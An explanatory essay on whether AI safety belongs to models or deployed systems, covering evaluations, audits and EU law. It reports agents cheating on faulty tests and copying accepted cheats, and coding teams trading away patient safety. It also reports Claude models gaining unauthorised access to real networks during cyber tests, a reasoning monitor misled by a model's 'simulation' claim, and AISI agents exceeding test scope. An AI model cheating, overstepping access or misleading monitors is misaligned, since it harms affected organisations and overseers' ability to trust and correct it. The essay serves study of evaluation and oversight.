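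*The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested four models on 156 cases about banking conduct rules, using five kinds of scaffolding. When a reviewer checked its work, qwen3.8-flash-next handled 93.6% of cases correctly and was the most compliant of the four models. It fell to 82.1%, the lowest of the four, when it could read the bank's policy only by searching for it. Scaffolding made no detectable difference to deepseek-v4.1-flash. The paper's title overstates its evidence, because a test of whether the effect of scaffolding differs between models fell just short of statistical significance.

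A useful measurement of a content filter counts both the attacks it stops and the harmless requests it refuses. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) reports both for filters that Anthropic trained to check the inputs and outputs of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The filters reduced the success rate of 10,000 synthetic jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the compute needed to run the system by 23.7%.

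An extra 0.38 points means about four more refusals in every 1,000 conversations. Whether the filter is worth using depends on how common attacks are and how much harm they could do. If one conversation in 100,000 were a serious attack (an invented figure), the filter would refuse about 380 harmless conversations for each attack attempted. This could easily be worthwhile for a filter against biological weapons but unreasonable for one against swearing.

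### One agent compared with nine

Systems with several agents are harder to predict, because each agent's output becomes part of another's input. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine agents running on the same model and doing the same jobs. In the team, a project manager split each job among eight coders, who couldn't message one another.

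One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500. Under the instructions, the program had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less.

No program can catch 95% of the sepsis cases and stay within the budget. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis. Catching 95% of those cases requires treating at least 27 people, which raises the average cost to at least $1,445. A program that stays within the budget can treat at most 14 people, so it misses at least half of the cases. The agents had to choose where to compromise, and the researchers used the share of sepsis cases caught as the safety score.

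Teams compromised on safety much more than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the team scored 59 points lower than the single agent. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about five for Opus 4.1 and one for Sonnet 4.6.

More capable models do not always make worse teams. The second job was a program that recommends news articles. The agents had to balance getting views against limiting misinformation, and the most popular articles were mostly misinformation. This time Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, while the other models' gaps were between 12 and 17.

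Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in groups to leave a problem to somebody else. A coding agent responsible for one module may never run the whole program on patient records. If it does run the program and finds that it misses cases, the agent may treat the problem as outside its assignment. Agents should usually stay within their assignments, which makes this failure harder to train away.

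To check the explanation, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the complete program, noticed harm and tried to fix it. Averaged across models, single agents scored 24.1 points higher than teams. After adjusting for those three behaviours, the difference was 3.9 points and no longer statistically significant.

This evidence is decent but correlational, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was given the outcome of each run before it read the transcripts. The explanation also worked less well for the news program, where the three behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap only with Opus 4.7.

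The attempted remedies are more informative because they changed the team but not the weights. Having agents review one another's code didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers' instructions emphasised safety. In the best remedy, the manager wrote a safety specification for everyone and made one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any file. On the sepsis job, this raised the average score by 31.8 points, slightly more than the advantage of using a single agent. It also worked on the news job, except that Opus 4.6 remained eight points short.

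This evidence is limited. The two goals conflict by design, so every gain in the safety score costs money, and the researchers chose the single agent's compromise as the target. A third set of tests, on consulting proposals, showed a clear gap with Opus 4.1 but smaller gaps with most other models. All five models were Claude models.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied a more specific failure in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code would fail. The only way to pass was a trick that the instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

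When agents running on gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents into teams with a shared record that listed each teammate's previous code and whether it was accepted or rejected. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% cheated.

The agents cheated because of one sentence in the team instructions, which mentioned that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When Vaid gave this sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. When Vaid removed it from the team instructions, 4 of 68 did. The agents weren't reacting to being in a team, at least until they had teammates' work to look at.

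Once they did, the effect was much larger. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In a separate experiment, Vaid controlled how many accepted cheats the record contained. A single accepted cheat raised gpt-5.6-luna's cheating rate from 44% to 96%. The same change took gpt-4.1 from 9% to 86% and gpt-5.6-terra from 17% to 58%.

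An accepted cheat could spread because it looks like permission or because it shows how to do the trick. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%, so permission has an effect. Copying was still common even with the cheat marked as disallowed, which suggests that showing how to do it matters too.

The cheating mostly did not carry over outside the conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% also cheated on their next problem, even though that problem's record was empty. Among agents whose first record had also been empty, 32% cheated. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. The weights were the same throughout, so the difference came from the text given to the model.

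Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see the code of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. The agents' work carried no labels. Cheating rose from 11% of agents in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating reached only 12%. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

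Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid tested no other Anthropic model but cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did. Most of the experiments started with a planted cheat, and all used programming problems with one faulty test, so we can't tell from them how often this happens in real companies.

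### Can tests of the parts show that the whole is safe?

Agents in a team don't behave independently, so a team may cheat more than its members' individual rates suggest. An assessor who knows only that 7% of agents cheat when they work alone might predict about one cheater in a team of 16, because 7% of 16 is 1.1. But if each agent has a 7% chance of cheating at the start, there is a 69% chance that at least one will, and once the others see that cheat marked as accepted, most of them may copy it.

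The 7% figure still helps to predict how often the first cheat occurs, but not what happens next. To predict that, the assessor needs to know what the agents can see of one another's work and how the system labels it.

A component can also do its own job well without making the system safe. In one of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer read the submitted code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But 59 of the 172 agents that saw those cheats went on to cheat, because the rejected code stayed in the shared record. Testing the reviewer or the record alone would have missed this weakness, which was in the connection between them.

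A system can also be safer than one of its parts. A model that is vulnerable to jailbreaks can be part of a system that blocks most of them, and a team that neglects patients can improve when one coder gets different instructions. So a bad result for one part doesn't prove that the whole system is unsafe, but it means the system's safety depends on the other parts continuing to work.

Evaluators don't need to run a full team for every test. Vaid's agents were affected by text in their input, and an evaluator can give a single agent the same text by writing a fake record of teammates' work, as many of the experiments did. Tests of parts predict much more when each part receives the inputs it would get in the finished system.

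It is hard to know which inputs to try. An accepted cheat is obvious to test once somebody has thought of it. But in the sepsis teams, the inputs that led to missed cases were ordinary instructions to write one module of a program, and nothing in them would have made an evaluator suspicious.

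## What must a safety assessment cover if the system is what matters?

A safety assessor might want to know what anyone could build from a model, or how one company's deployed system will behave. These questions call for different tests. If a company plans to publish a model's weights, the assessor has to consider every prompt, tool and database somebody might add, and look for the worst result. If the shoe shop wants to know whether its chatbot will promise refunds, the assessor should test the chatbot as the shop has set it up, using the kinds of messages customers send.

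The result of a safety assessment of one system doesn't carry over to another system that combines the same model with different components. A model that can break into networks when evaluators give it hacking tools may be harmless in a product that has none.

### What could anyone build from this model?

Let m be a model, S(m) the set of all systems that somebody could build on it, and φ(s) the score of a system s on some test, such as the share of simulated break-ins it completes. The most that anyone could get out of the model is

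φmax(m) = max { φ(s) : s ∈ S(m) }

If the worry is theft or open release, S(m) should also include systems built on fine-tuned versions of the model.

Evaluators can only ever test some of these systems. Call the tested ones T. Every system in T is also in S(m), so

max { φ(s) : s ∈ T } ≤ φmax(m)

The best score anyone has found is therefore a lower bound on the maximum. Suppose evaluators try three systems, which complete 10%, 25% and 40% of the break-ins. They then know that the maximum is at least 40%, but someone else may still find a prompt that gets 70%. If all three systems had scored zero, the evaluators would know only that the maximum is at least zero, which is true of any model.

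A long, unsuccessful search by skilled people is some evidence that the maximum is low. But the strength of that evidence depends on how hard they looked and how much better an attacker might do, and the scores measure neither.

The operator of a deployed system has already chosen its configuration, so there is no maximum to search for. The difficulty is that tests can miss rare failures. If a chatbot behaves well in all 500 test conversations, its true failure rate could still be about 0.6%. For a product with 100,000 conversations a day, that would mean about 600 daily failures.

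### Counting the configurations

Suppose an evaluator wants to test a model with three system prompts, four sets of tools, three computing budgets, and a content filter that is either on or off. That makes

3 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 72 configurations

Testing all 72 combinations of settings on 100 tasks, with five runs of each task to average out chance, takes 72 × 100 × 5 = 36,000 runs. This is affordable at a dollar a run, but it comes to about $6 million at $168 a run, the typical cost of a successful attack in one recent test of a leading model. Ten more on/off settings would multiply the number of runs by 1,024, to almost 37 million.

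Five runs per task isn't many, either. When the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated company network called The Last Ones, the model completed the whole 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts. If its true success rate was 30%, five attempts would all have failed about one time in six, and AISI might have reported that no model could complete the attack. Large token budgets make repetition expensive. For some older models, AISI made 15 attempts with up to 10 million tokens but only five with up to 100 million.

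Testing many configurations also creates a smaller problem in the other direction. Suppose all 72 configurations have the same true success rate of 50%. With 500 runs each, the highest score would probably be about 55% by chance alone. Evaluators who report the highest of many scores should rerun that configuration before trusting the result.

### Shortcuts and what they miss

Evaluators who want to know how capable a system anyone could build can skip most of the weak configurations and focus on elicitation, the search for whatever brings out the most a model can do. Testing only the configuration with the best prompt, all the tools, the largest budget and no filter reduces the 72 configurations to one and the 36,000 runs to 500.

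Evaluators have to guess which configuration is strongest. Choosing the best option for each setting separately doesn't always work, because settings interact. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, for example, GPT-6 Astra did better with no reasoning than with a little. The largest budget tested is also limited by what somebody was willing to pay. AISI found that raising the usual caps on computing changes how capable agents appear and how fast the field seems to be advancing.

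Software testers use a shortcut that involves less guessing. They cover every pair of settings without covering every combination. Twelve well-chosen configurations, or 6,000 runs, are enough to test each prompt with each tool set, each tool set with each budget, and so on. This method can miss a danger that needs three particular settings at once, such as a hacking manual in the prompt, a tool for running code, and a budget large enough to use both.

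AISI has also released a tool that keeps running tests where the results are uncertain and stops where they are precise or stable. This is a sensible way to spend money on measuring success rates, but it is less suitable for rare failures, since a score can look stable for a hundred runs even if the system fails badly once in a thousand.

Another common approach is to test with safeguards off, to see what the model can do, and again with safeguards on, to see how much they prevent. But one product can have several "on" settings. OpenAI, for example, applies stricter limits on cybersecurity help to accounts it considers higher risk. Nor does disabling a filter turn every safeguard off, because the refusals trained into the model's weights remain. On OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If a model refuses some tasks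 in a capability test, its score will understate what it can do, and the more it refuses, the larger the understatement.

For a system already in use, an assessor can list the changes that require a new test, such as a new model version, a new tool or a rewritten system prompt. This catches deliberate changes, but it wouldn't have caught the 2025 fault in Claude's token selection, which was unintended. A list can also miss a series of small edits that together make a very different product, because no single edit seems worth a test.

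### Zero Energy

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published in December 2026, reports on what people could build from two OpenAI models. It describes a simulated company network with stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI and the security firm SpecterOps spent five months on the network.

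GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 of its runs that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards off, on a network that no one was defending. A set-up error also gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. The test used a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra.

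The result shows that a system built on GPT-6.2 Astra can break into a well-secured network without human help if it starts with that access. The system succeeded in all 12 attempts, which would be surprising if its true success rate were much below 78%. The result is weaker evidence about an attacker who starts with less access, or about a company whose staff would notice the intrusion. As AISI points out, it also doesn't measure how often the public product would help with an attack.

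Switching the safeguards off was the right choice for this test, because leaving the filters on would have mixed up the models' ability with the quality of the filters. OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models' cyber capability describes a level of ability, and AISI considers the result consistent with that rating. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are harder to interpret. They show only that the model failed with AISI's set-up, and it might have succeeded with a better one.

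### Is safety a property of the model?

If the same model can be dangerous in AISI's test and well behaved in a product, models themselves may seem neither safe nor unsafe. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue roughly this about misuse in *AI safety is not a model property*, because whether an output does harm usually depends on context that the model doesn't have.

Their best example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email might tell an employee that a project deadline is close and that the details are attached. Nothing in that text is malicious, because the harm is in the attachment, which the model has no access to. A model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails, which would make it useless to people who want help with legitimate ones. Similarly, a propagandist can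 ask a model for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading part later.

Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences against misuse placed outside the model, where attacks arrive. Email scanners and lists of blocked links work against phishing whether a person or a model wrote the message. They also recommend comparing a new model's risks with those of existing technology, and testing models mainly for early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do. Outsiders should lead this testing, because a developer has little reason to look hard for misuse that it can't prevent. If it found any, it would have to release the model knowing about it.

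They allow some exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so a model should refuse to make them. They originally listed nonconsensual intimate images of adults as another exception, but later corrected this because a model can't detect whether the person consented. A developer can block such images only by blocking all intimate images, which they consider a worthwhile tradeoff.

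This correction weakens the general argument a little. The model lacks context in both cases, yet refusing everything is reasonable for nude images and absurd for emails, because people lose much more when a model refuses harmless requests about email. So people lose out when a model refuses harmless requests for lack of context, but that doesn't always make refusing a mistake.

Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its surroundings, and that blanket statements either way don't help. This is right, and the clearest reason is that weights can be released or stolen. The developer's filters and monitoring stay on its servers, so a copy of the weights comes with only the safeguards that training put there.

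In October 2026, AISI reported on open-weight protein models whose developers had removed dangerous material from the training data. It found that this was effective and selective, but that fine-tuning could undo it. An assessor who looked only at deployed products would have no reason to test this kind of safeguard, even though it may be the only one left after a model is released.

The model also needs its own assessment because openly released models aren't far behind the best closed ones. AISI found in the summer of 2026 that two recent open-weight models matched the cyber skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. If the abilities used to beat Zero Energy spread at the same rate, freely downloadable models would have them in the first half of 2027. They may not spread that fast, though, and AISI cautions against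 using this finding to predict whether open models will match the larger recent jumps in ability.

Narayanan and Kapoor could accept most of this. Testing a model for early warning is much the same as estimating φmax(m). They would add that someone can always misuse a model, so the assessor should ask how much risk the model adds. In 2024, they cited an analysis that found open models added little risk in one part of cybersecurity, the automated search for vulnerabilities. Somebody should repeat that analysis after Zero Energy.

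### When the system under test isn't the one on paper

An assessor also needs to check that the system ran in its documented configuration. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. An outside partner had built the tests, in which Claude received a fictional scenario and instructions to retrieve a secret piece of text from a target machine. The prompts stated that Claude had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

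The models ran without the cyber safeguards that come with Anthropic's products, which is normal in such tests. None of the prompts specified which machines were part of the exercise. The evaluators correctly believed that the system had no filters, but they were wrong to believe that it had no internet connection and that its target was harmless.

Checking the connection before the tests would have been much easier than finding out afterwards what had happened. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test transcripts and identified three incidents. It found the fourth in August, in transcripts the first search had missed. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. It found nothing else as serious.

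The open connection doesn't explain everything, because the models had a lot of evidence that they were on the real internet. To see how much this evidence mattered, Anthropic restarted runs from particular points and changed what the model could see. Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often when it saw hints that nobody had authorised the attack, but Claude Mythos 5 stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The weights and most of the transcript stayed the same, so this is a good way to separate a fault in the test environment from a fault in the model.

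Anthropic also checked which of its safeguards would have stopped the three incidents it studied in depth. The cyber filters for Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three, and the filters in Claude Code's automatic mode would have blocked two. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning described the environment as a simulation and the monitor treated that description as true. It is easy to overlook that the monitor depends on text from the model it checks when the two are tested separately.

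Anthropic's pre-release tests had given no warning of behaviour this severe. They had never included a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was real. The gap was in the kinds of situation tested, not the number of prompts or tools, so an evaluator could have tried all 72 configurations in the example above without closing it.

Anthropic has since built such a test. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly in this case, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is unsure how far these rates apply to the real world.

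AISI had an incident of its own that summer, but the internet access in its test was deliberate, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests models under permissive conditions, with some safety filters off, to find risks before they reach the public. OpenAI adds that live access let the agents download tools, as a human attacker would. The prompt identified the networks that were part of the exercise and named several systems that weren't. AISI still found 19 events in which agents went beyond the scope of the test. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another company's models.

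The agents did this even though they had been told what was off limits. Similarly, Claude had been told that it had no internet connection, but it still had one. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. By October 1, it had tightened its controls on internet access, started monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designs them, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

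### Five kinds of audit

In 2023, Sharkey and colleagues warned that tests designed to bring out dangerous abilities can themselves be dangerous. They recommended risk assessments before the riskiest tests and official certification for the people who run them. They wanted these rules to apply only to models considerably larger than those of 2023, to avoid holding back a young field.

They also argued that testing the system is only one of five kinds of audit, because a system's effects on the world depend on many things that happen around it.

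| Audit | What the auditor checks | An example |
|---|---|---|
| System evaluation | What the system can do and what it tends to do, during and after training | Can it break into a network? |
| Security audit | Whether anyone could steal the system, or the system could gain access that nobody meant it to have | Is the test environment really offline? |
| Deployment audit | Who will get access, when, to which functions and with what guardrails | May customers fine-tune the model? |
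| Training design audit | The data, methods and computing that the developer plans to use | Will the model interact with real people while it trains? |
| Governance audit | The company's structure, incentives and division of responsibility | Who can stop a release? |

Deployment audits cover access that a developer gives a system on purpose, and security audits cover access that the system gets by accident. Anthropic's open connection therefore falls under a security audit, while AISI's decision to allow internet access is closer to what a deployment audit covers. Improving the cybersecurity tests, which are system evaluations, wouldn't have addressed either.

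One of the main recommendations from Sharkey and colleagues is to audit any proposal to expand a system's affordances, such as giving it a new tool or removing a guardrail. They count adding users as an expansion too. They suggest releasing a system in stages, first to trusted evaluators and eventually to the public, with an audit before each stage.

Under the recommendation, the amount of auditing should increase with both the system's capabilities and its affordances. The shoe shop would need only a quick check to let its chatbot look up delivery dates, while a highly capable model given new access to a company's servers would need a full audit. But the recommendation covers only proposed expansions, so it would not have applied to Anthropic's tests, which nobody proposed to connect to the internet.

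Sharkey and colleagues also want developers to decide in advance what they will do if an evaluation goes badly, such as pausing training, and to make those plans enforceable. They see little purpose in running evaluations without such plans. This goes too far, since a bad result can still warn other people, but a result that can't change any decision is worth less.

### From components to companies

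*An AI System Evaluation Framework for Advancing AI Safety* (Xia and Zhu, 2024) divides evaluation into a component level and a system level. Evaluators test the data, model, guardrails and ordinary software separately, then test the system as a whole, including its access to tools. In the paper's example, a self-driving car with a model that recognises objects well may still park unsafely, because the car also has to steer precisely and avoid obstacles.

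The framework helped move attention from models to systems, but Xia and Zhu set the integration of AI and non-AI components outside the paper's scope, even though they call it critical. The weakness in Vaid's experiment with an AI reviewer was in this kind of integration. The framework also assesses guardrails more by general qualities, such as whether operators can adapt them to different uses, than by how well they work in a given system. A filter could do well on those qualities and still let through most attacks on a particular product.

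Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, think even the system is too small a unit to assess. They want outside auditors to assess the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions, because an auditor can be right about one system and wrong about the company. They describe four ways this can happen.

An auditor might examine only the well-protected public product while the company's staff use an internal tool with wider permissions and fewer filters. The configuration might change after the audit; Claude Code's changed three times in six weeks. Combining parts that are each safe might create a risk. The computers that store the weights might also be insecure, even if the public service is secure.

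Because no audit can rule out every error, Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. A level 1 audit takes a few weeks and examines one system, mostly through an API. A level 2 audit takes months, also covers company practices, and gives auditors deeper access. At levels 3 and 4, auditors would also try to detect deliberate deception by the company, but they don't yet have the methods to do this. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 soon for the leading companies.

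It also recommends that each audit finding list the assumptions it depends on and expire automatically when one of them stops being true. This deals with changing configurations better than the 2023 proposal for a new audit after every change in system parameters. For example, a finding about Claude Code that depended on the default reasoning effort would have expired when Anthropic lowered that default, and everyone relying on the finding would have known. But someone would have to monitor the settings continuously, with the company's permission.

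The two proposals differ more on who should have power. Sharkey and colleagues want a publicly accountable institution to make the final decision on the riskiest training runs. Brundage and colleagues rely mainly on private auditors, with insurers and government buyers giving companies a reason to hire them. Their proposal mostly leaves out openly released models and companies that only deploy somebody else's system. The shoe shop's chatbot would therefore get no audit of its own, and its safety would depend partly on an audit of the model's developer that didn't consider how the shop uses the model.

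The proposals agree on a great deal, including the need for outside auditors with access to confidential information. Charlotte Stix of Apollo Research is an author of both, so their agreement isn't independent. Several of her co-authors on the 2026 paper work for organisations, including METR, that assess AI or insure against its risks and could gain work from more auditing.

An arrangement of this kind is already under way. Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate its four incidents, initially for eight weeks. METR has access to transcripts from outside the period in question and to employees, who may share confidential information. The investigation is about as deep as a level 2 audit but narrower in scope, and Anthropic agreed to it only after the incidents had occurred.

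### Model cards and system cards

Most people outside AI companies have to rely on what developers publish. The main document is the system card, which OpenAI and Anthropic used to call a model card. It describes what a new model can do, how it behaves and which risks the developer found, often with results from outside testers.

"System card" is a more accurate name than the older "model card", since every result in the document comes from a system. But the name could mislead readers into thinking that the card describes only one system. A card may have to cover the model with its safeguards off, the same model through an API, and a product with its own prompts and filters. At OpenAI, it may also have to cover the stricter limits for higher-risk accounts. A refusal rate measured in one of these configurations can be quite wrong for another.

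The cards are usually weakest on configuration details. Brundage and colleagues write that public information rarely gives the precise conditions of an evaluation, or enough detail to judge whether its conclusions generalise. Readers may also be unable to tell whether a company softened or withheld bad results. To interpret a percentage, they would need to know at least the model version, system prompt, tools, computing budget, number of runs and which safeguards were on.

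Companies have a fair reason to keep some of this private, because an exact description of a filter helps people get around it. Brundage and colleagues would give auditors the full details and the public a shorter version. Even a short version can include the facts that matter most. In its account of Zero Energy, AISI made clear that the safeguards were off and the models had extra access. Without those two facts, many readers would have concluded that anyone with a ChatGPT subscription could do the same.

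System cards also describe a model at the time of its release. Anthropic's earlier system cards had reported only milder forms of the behaviour seen in its four incidents, such as reckless actions in pursuit of a task. The company now plans to publish what it learns about its models between system cards, with set criteria for what it reports and when.

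## Do laws require the model or the system to be assessed?

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to assess both the high-risk AI systems and the most advanced general-purpose models they supply. As of December 2026, only the duties for models apply, because the EU has postponed those for high-risk systems. US state laws on advanced AI focus mainly on models, and China's rules on services offered to the public.

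None of these approaches covers only the model or only the system. The EU's rules for models also cover prompts and tools, and China's rules for services also cover training data.

### The two tracks of the EU AI Act

Article 3(1) of the EU AI Act defines an AI system by its function, in wording close to the OECD's. The duties that apply to a system depend mostly on its purpose. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as lifts, or if its purpose is on a list that includes screening job applicants and judging who can repay a loan.

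The shoe shop's chatbot isn't high-risk. Its provider mainly has to make sure that customers know they are talking to a machine.

The duties for general-purpose models depend on how capable the model is, whatever anyone uses it for.

| | High-risk AI systems | General-purpose AI models | General-purpose AI models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main article | 16 | 53 | 55, in addition to 53 |
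| What the provider must do | Manage risks, keep records, allow for human oversight, and check the system against the Act's requirements before selling it | Document the model, inform companies that build on it, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data | Evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft |
| Does it apply in December 2026? | No | Yes | Yes |

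Article 3(63) of the EU AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as "an AI model" that displays significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The Act does not define "AI model" itself. Recital 97 explains only that a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become an AI system.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ calculations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. There are exceptions in both directions. For example, a model that took 10²⁴ calculations to train but can only transcribe speech isn't general-purpose.

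Under the Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Its provider can argue that the model isn't among the most advanced, but the Commission won't accept that filters or other safeguards make it safe enough to escape the category. Safeguards count as a way of meeting the duties that apply to models in the category, so a provider can't avoid assessing a dangerous model by selling it only inside a well-protected product.

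### What applies in December 2026

The duties for general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's powers to demand information, access models and order recalls followed a year later.

The duties for high-risk systems were also due to start in August 2026. But the law firm Cooley reports that an amending EU law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on July 27. High-risk systems on the list of purposes now have until December 2, 2027, and those that are part of regulated products have until August 2, 2028.

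A company selling software that ranks job applicants doesn't yet have to assess it under the Act, but the company that trained the model inside it may already have to assess the model. This order is a bit odd, since we know what the ranking software is for and who would be harmed if it went wrong. The order came from delays in the timetable, not from a decision that models matter more.

The Omnibus also added two bans, which took effect on December 2, 2026. According to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, they cover AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent or child sexual abuse material. It makes sense to apply the first ban to systems, because an image service's operator can check who is in the pictures, which a model can't do, or block such images altogether.

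Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the Omnibus expands the enforcement role of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. In the Commission's original proposal, the office would also supervise AI systems built on a model from the same provider. That would help with a product like ChatGPT, where one company controls both the model and the system, and separate regulators would have to examine much the same thing.

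### How the model rules reach into systems

Companies can show that they meet the duties for models by following the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The Code's chapter on safety and security covers models with systemic risk "and not AI systems", according to the chapter's introduction. But the same paragraph requires assessments to consider the system architecture, other software and computing power that people could foreseeably combine with the model.

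Under the glossary, one model can have many versions, including versions with different tools or safeguards, and "model" usually means all the versions that together create the risk. Sun and colleagues would describe two versions with the same weights but different tools as one model in two systems. The chapter therefore regulates many systems under the term "model".

This is clearest in the rules on elicitation. Developers who sign must use the best available methods to bring out what a model can do, such as changing its scaffolding, tools and computing budget, or fine-tuning it. They must meet at least two standards:

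- They must match the skill of the people who might misuse the model.
- They must match the way people are expected to use it, with equivalent scaffolding or access to tools.

The first standard is about what an attacker could build, and the second is about the products customers will probably get. If a developer plans to put a model in a coding agent that can run commands, testing the model only in a chat window isn't enough. The developer also has to consider the uses of similar models that it knows about, unless it can rule them out for its own model.

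But developers often don't know how other companies use their models. The shoe shop has no reason to send its system prompt to the company that trained its model, and the Code requires developers to describe how their models fit into AI systems only as far as they know. The rules work best for the developer's own products, which it must monitor after release, and worst for unusual products that other companies build.

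Measure 5.1 lists safeguards that developers can use. Some are changes to the model, such as removing dangerous training data or training it to refuse certain requests, while others are parts of the system around it, such as filters on inputs and outputs or limiting access to vetted customers. The developer has to choose safeguards that withstand attacks, including fine-tuning, and that suit the way it releases the model. A developer that publishes the weights therefore can't rely only on a filter on its own servers.

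The report that developers send to the AI Office must compare the risks when safeguards are in place with the risks when testers have drawn out everything the model can do. It must also explain what conditions would invalidate the developer's argument that the model is safe. This resembles the expiring audit findings proposed by Brundage and colleagues, except that the developer writes the conditions itself.

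Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the Code's standard with what eight developers had reported about their tests. One practice it found was flexible token limits in cybersecurity tests. However, a published description of a method is weak evidence that the testers used it well, and the AI Office will see more than the public does.

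### When does a modifier become a provider?

A model often passes through several companies, and the Act gives duties to whoever counts as its provider. The European Commission's guidelines treat everything the original developer does to a model after its main training run starts as work on the same model. If OpenAI fine-tunes one of its models ten times, the results still count as one model with one set of duties.

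Fine-tuning by another company can create a new model with a new provider. In principle, this happens when the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Since that is hard to measure, the guidelines suggest a simpler test. If C is the computation used to train the original model and C′ is the computation used to modify it, the modifier normally becomes a provider when

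C′ / C > 1/3

If a model's original training took 6 × 10²⁵ calculations, a company that uses more than a third of that number, 2 × 10²⁵, to modify the model becomes the provider of the modified model. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant threshold, which is 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk and 10²³ for any other general-purpose model.

The Commission chose a ratio because training a large model takes more computation than training a small one on the same documents. With a fixed limit, a modest change to a very large model could count while a drastic change to a small one would not.

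A new provider needs to document only its own modification, such as the data it added. But if the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too, so the new provider must assess the modified model and notify the Commission.

A company can also become the provider of a model without changing it. Suppose a developer outside Europe clearly rules out any use of its model in the EU, and the shoe shop builds its chatbot on that model anyway. The Commission would then consider the shop to be the model's provider. This stops models from reaching Europeans with nobody responsible for them, though the shop would be unable to document how the developer trained the model.

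### Cheap changes and changes outside the weights

One objection to the one-third test is that the amount of computation used to modify a model is a poor guide to the effect of the modification. The fine-tuning that Davidson and colleagues reviewed could improve a model a great deal, yet it typically used less than a thirtieth of the computation needed to reach the threshold. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the threshold and describes the test as mainly a preparation for the future.

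Changes outside the weights don't affect this measure. Writing a new system prompt, connecting a web browser or replacing the scaffolding involves no training, so C′ is zero. The change of scaffolding that sharply raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 therefore does not count as a modification.

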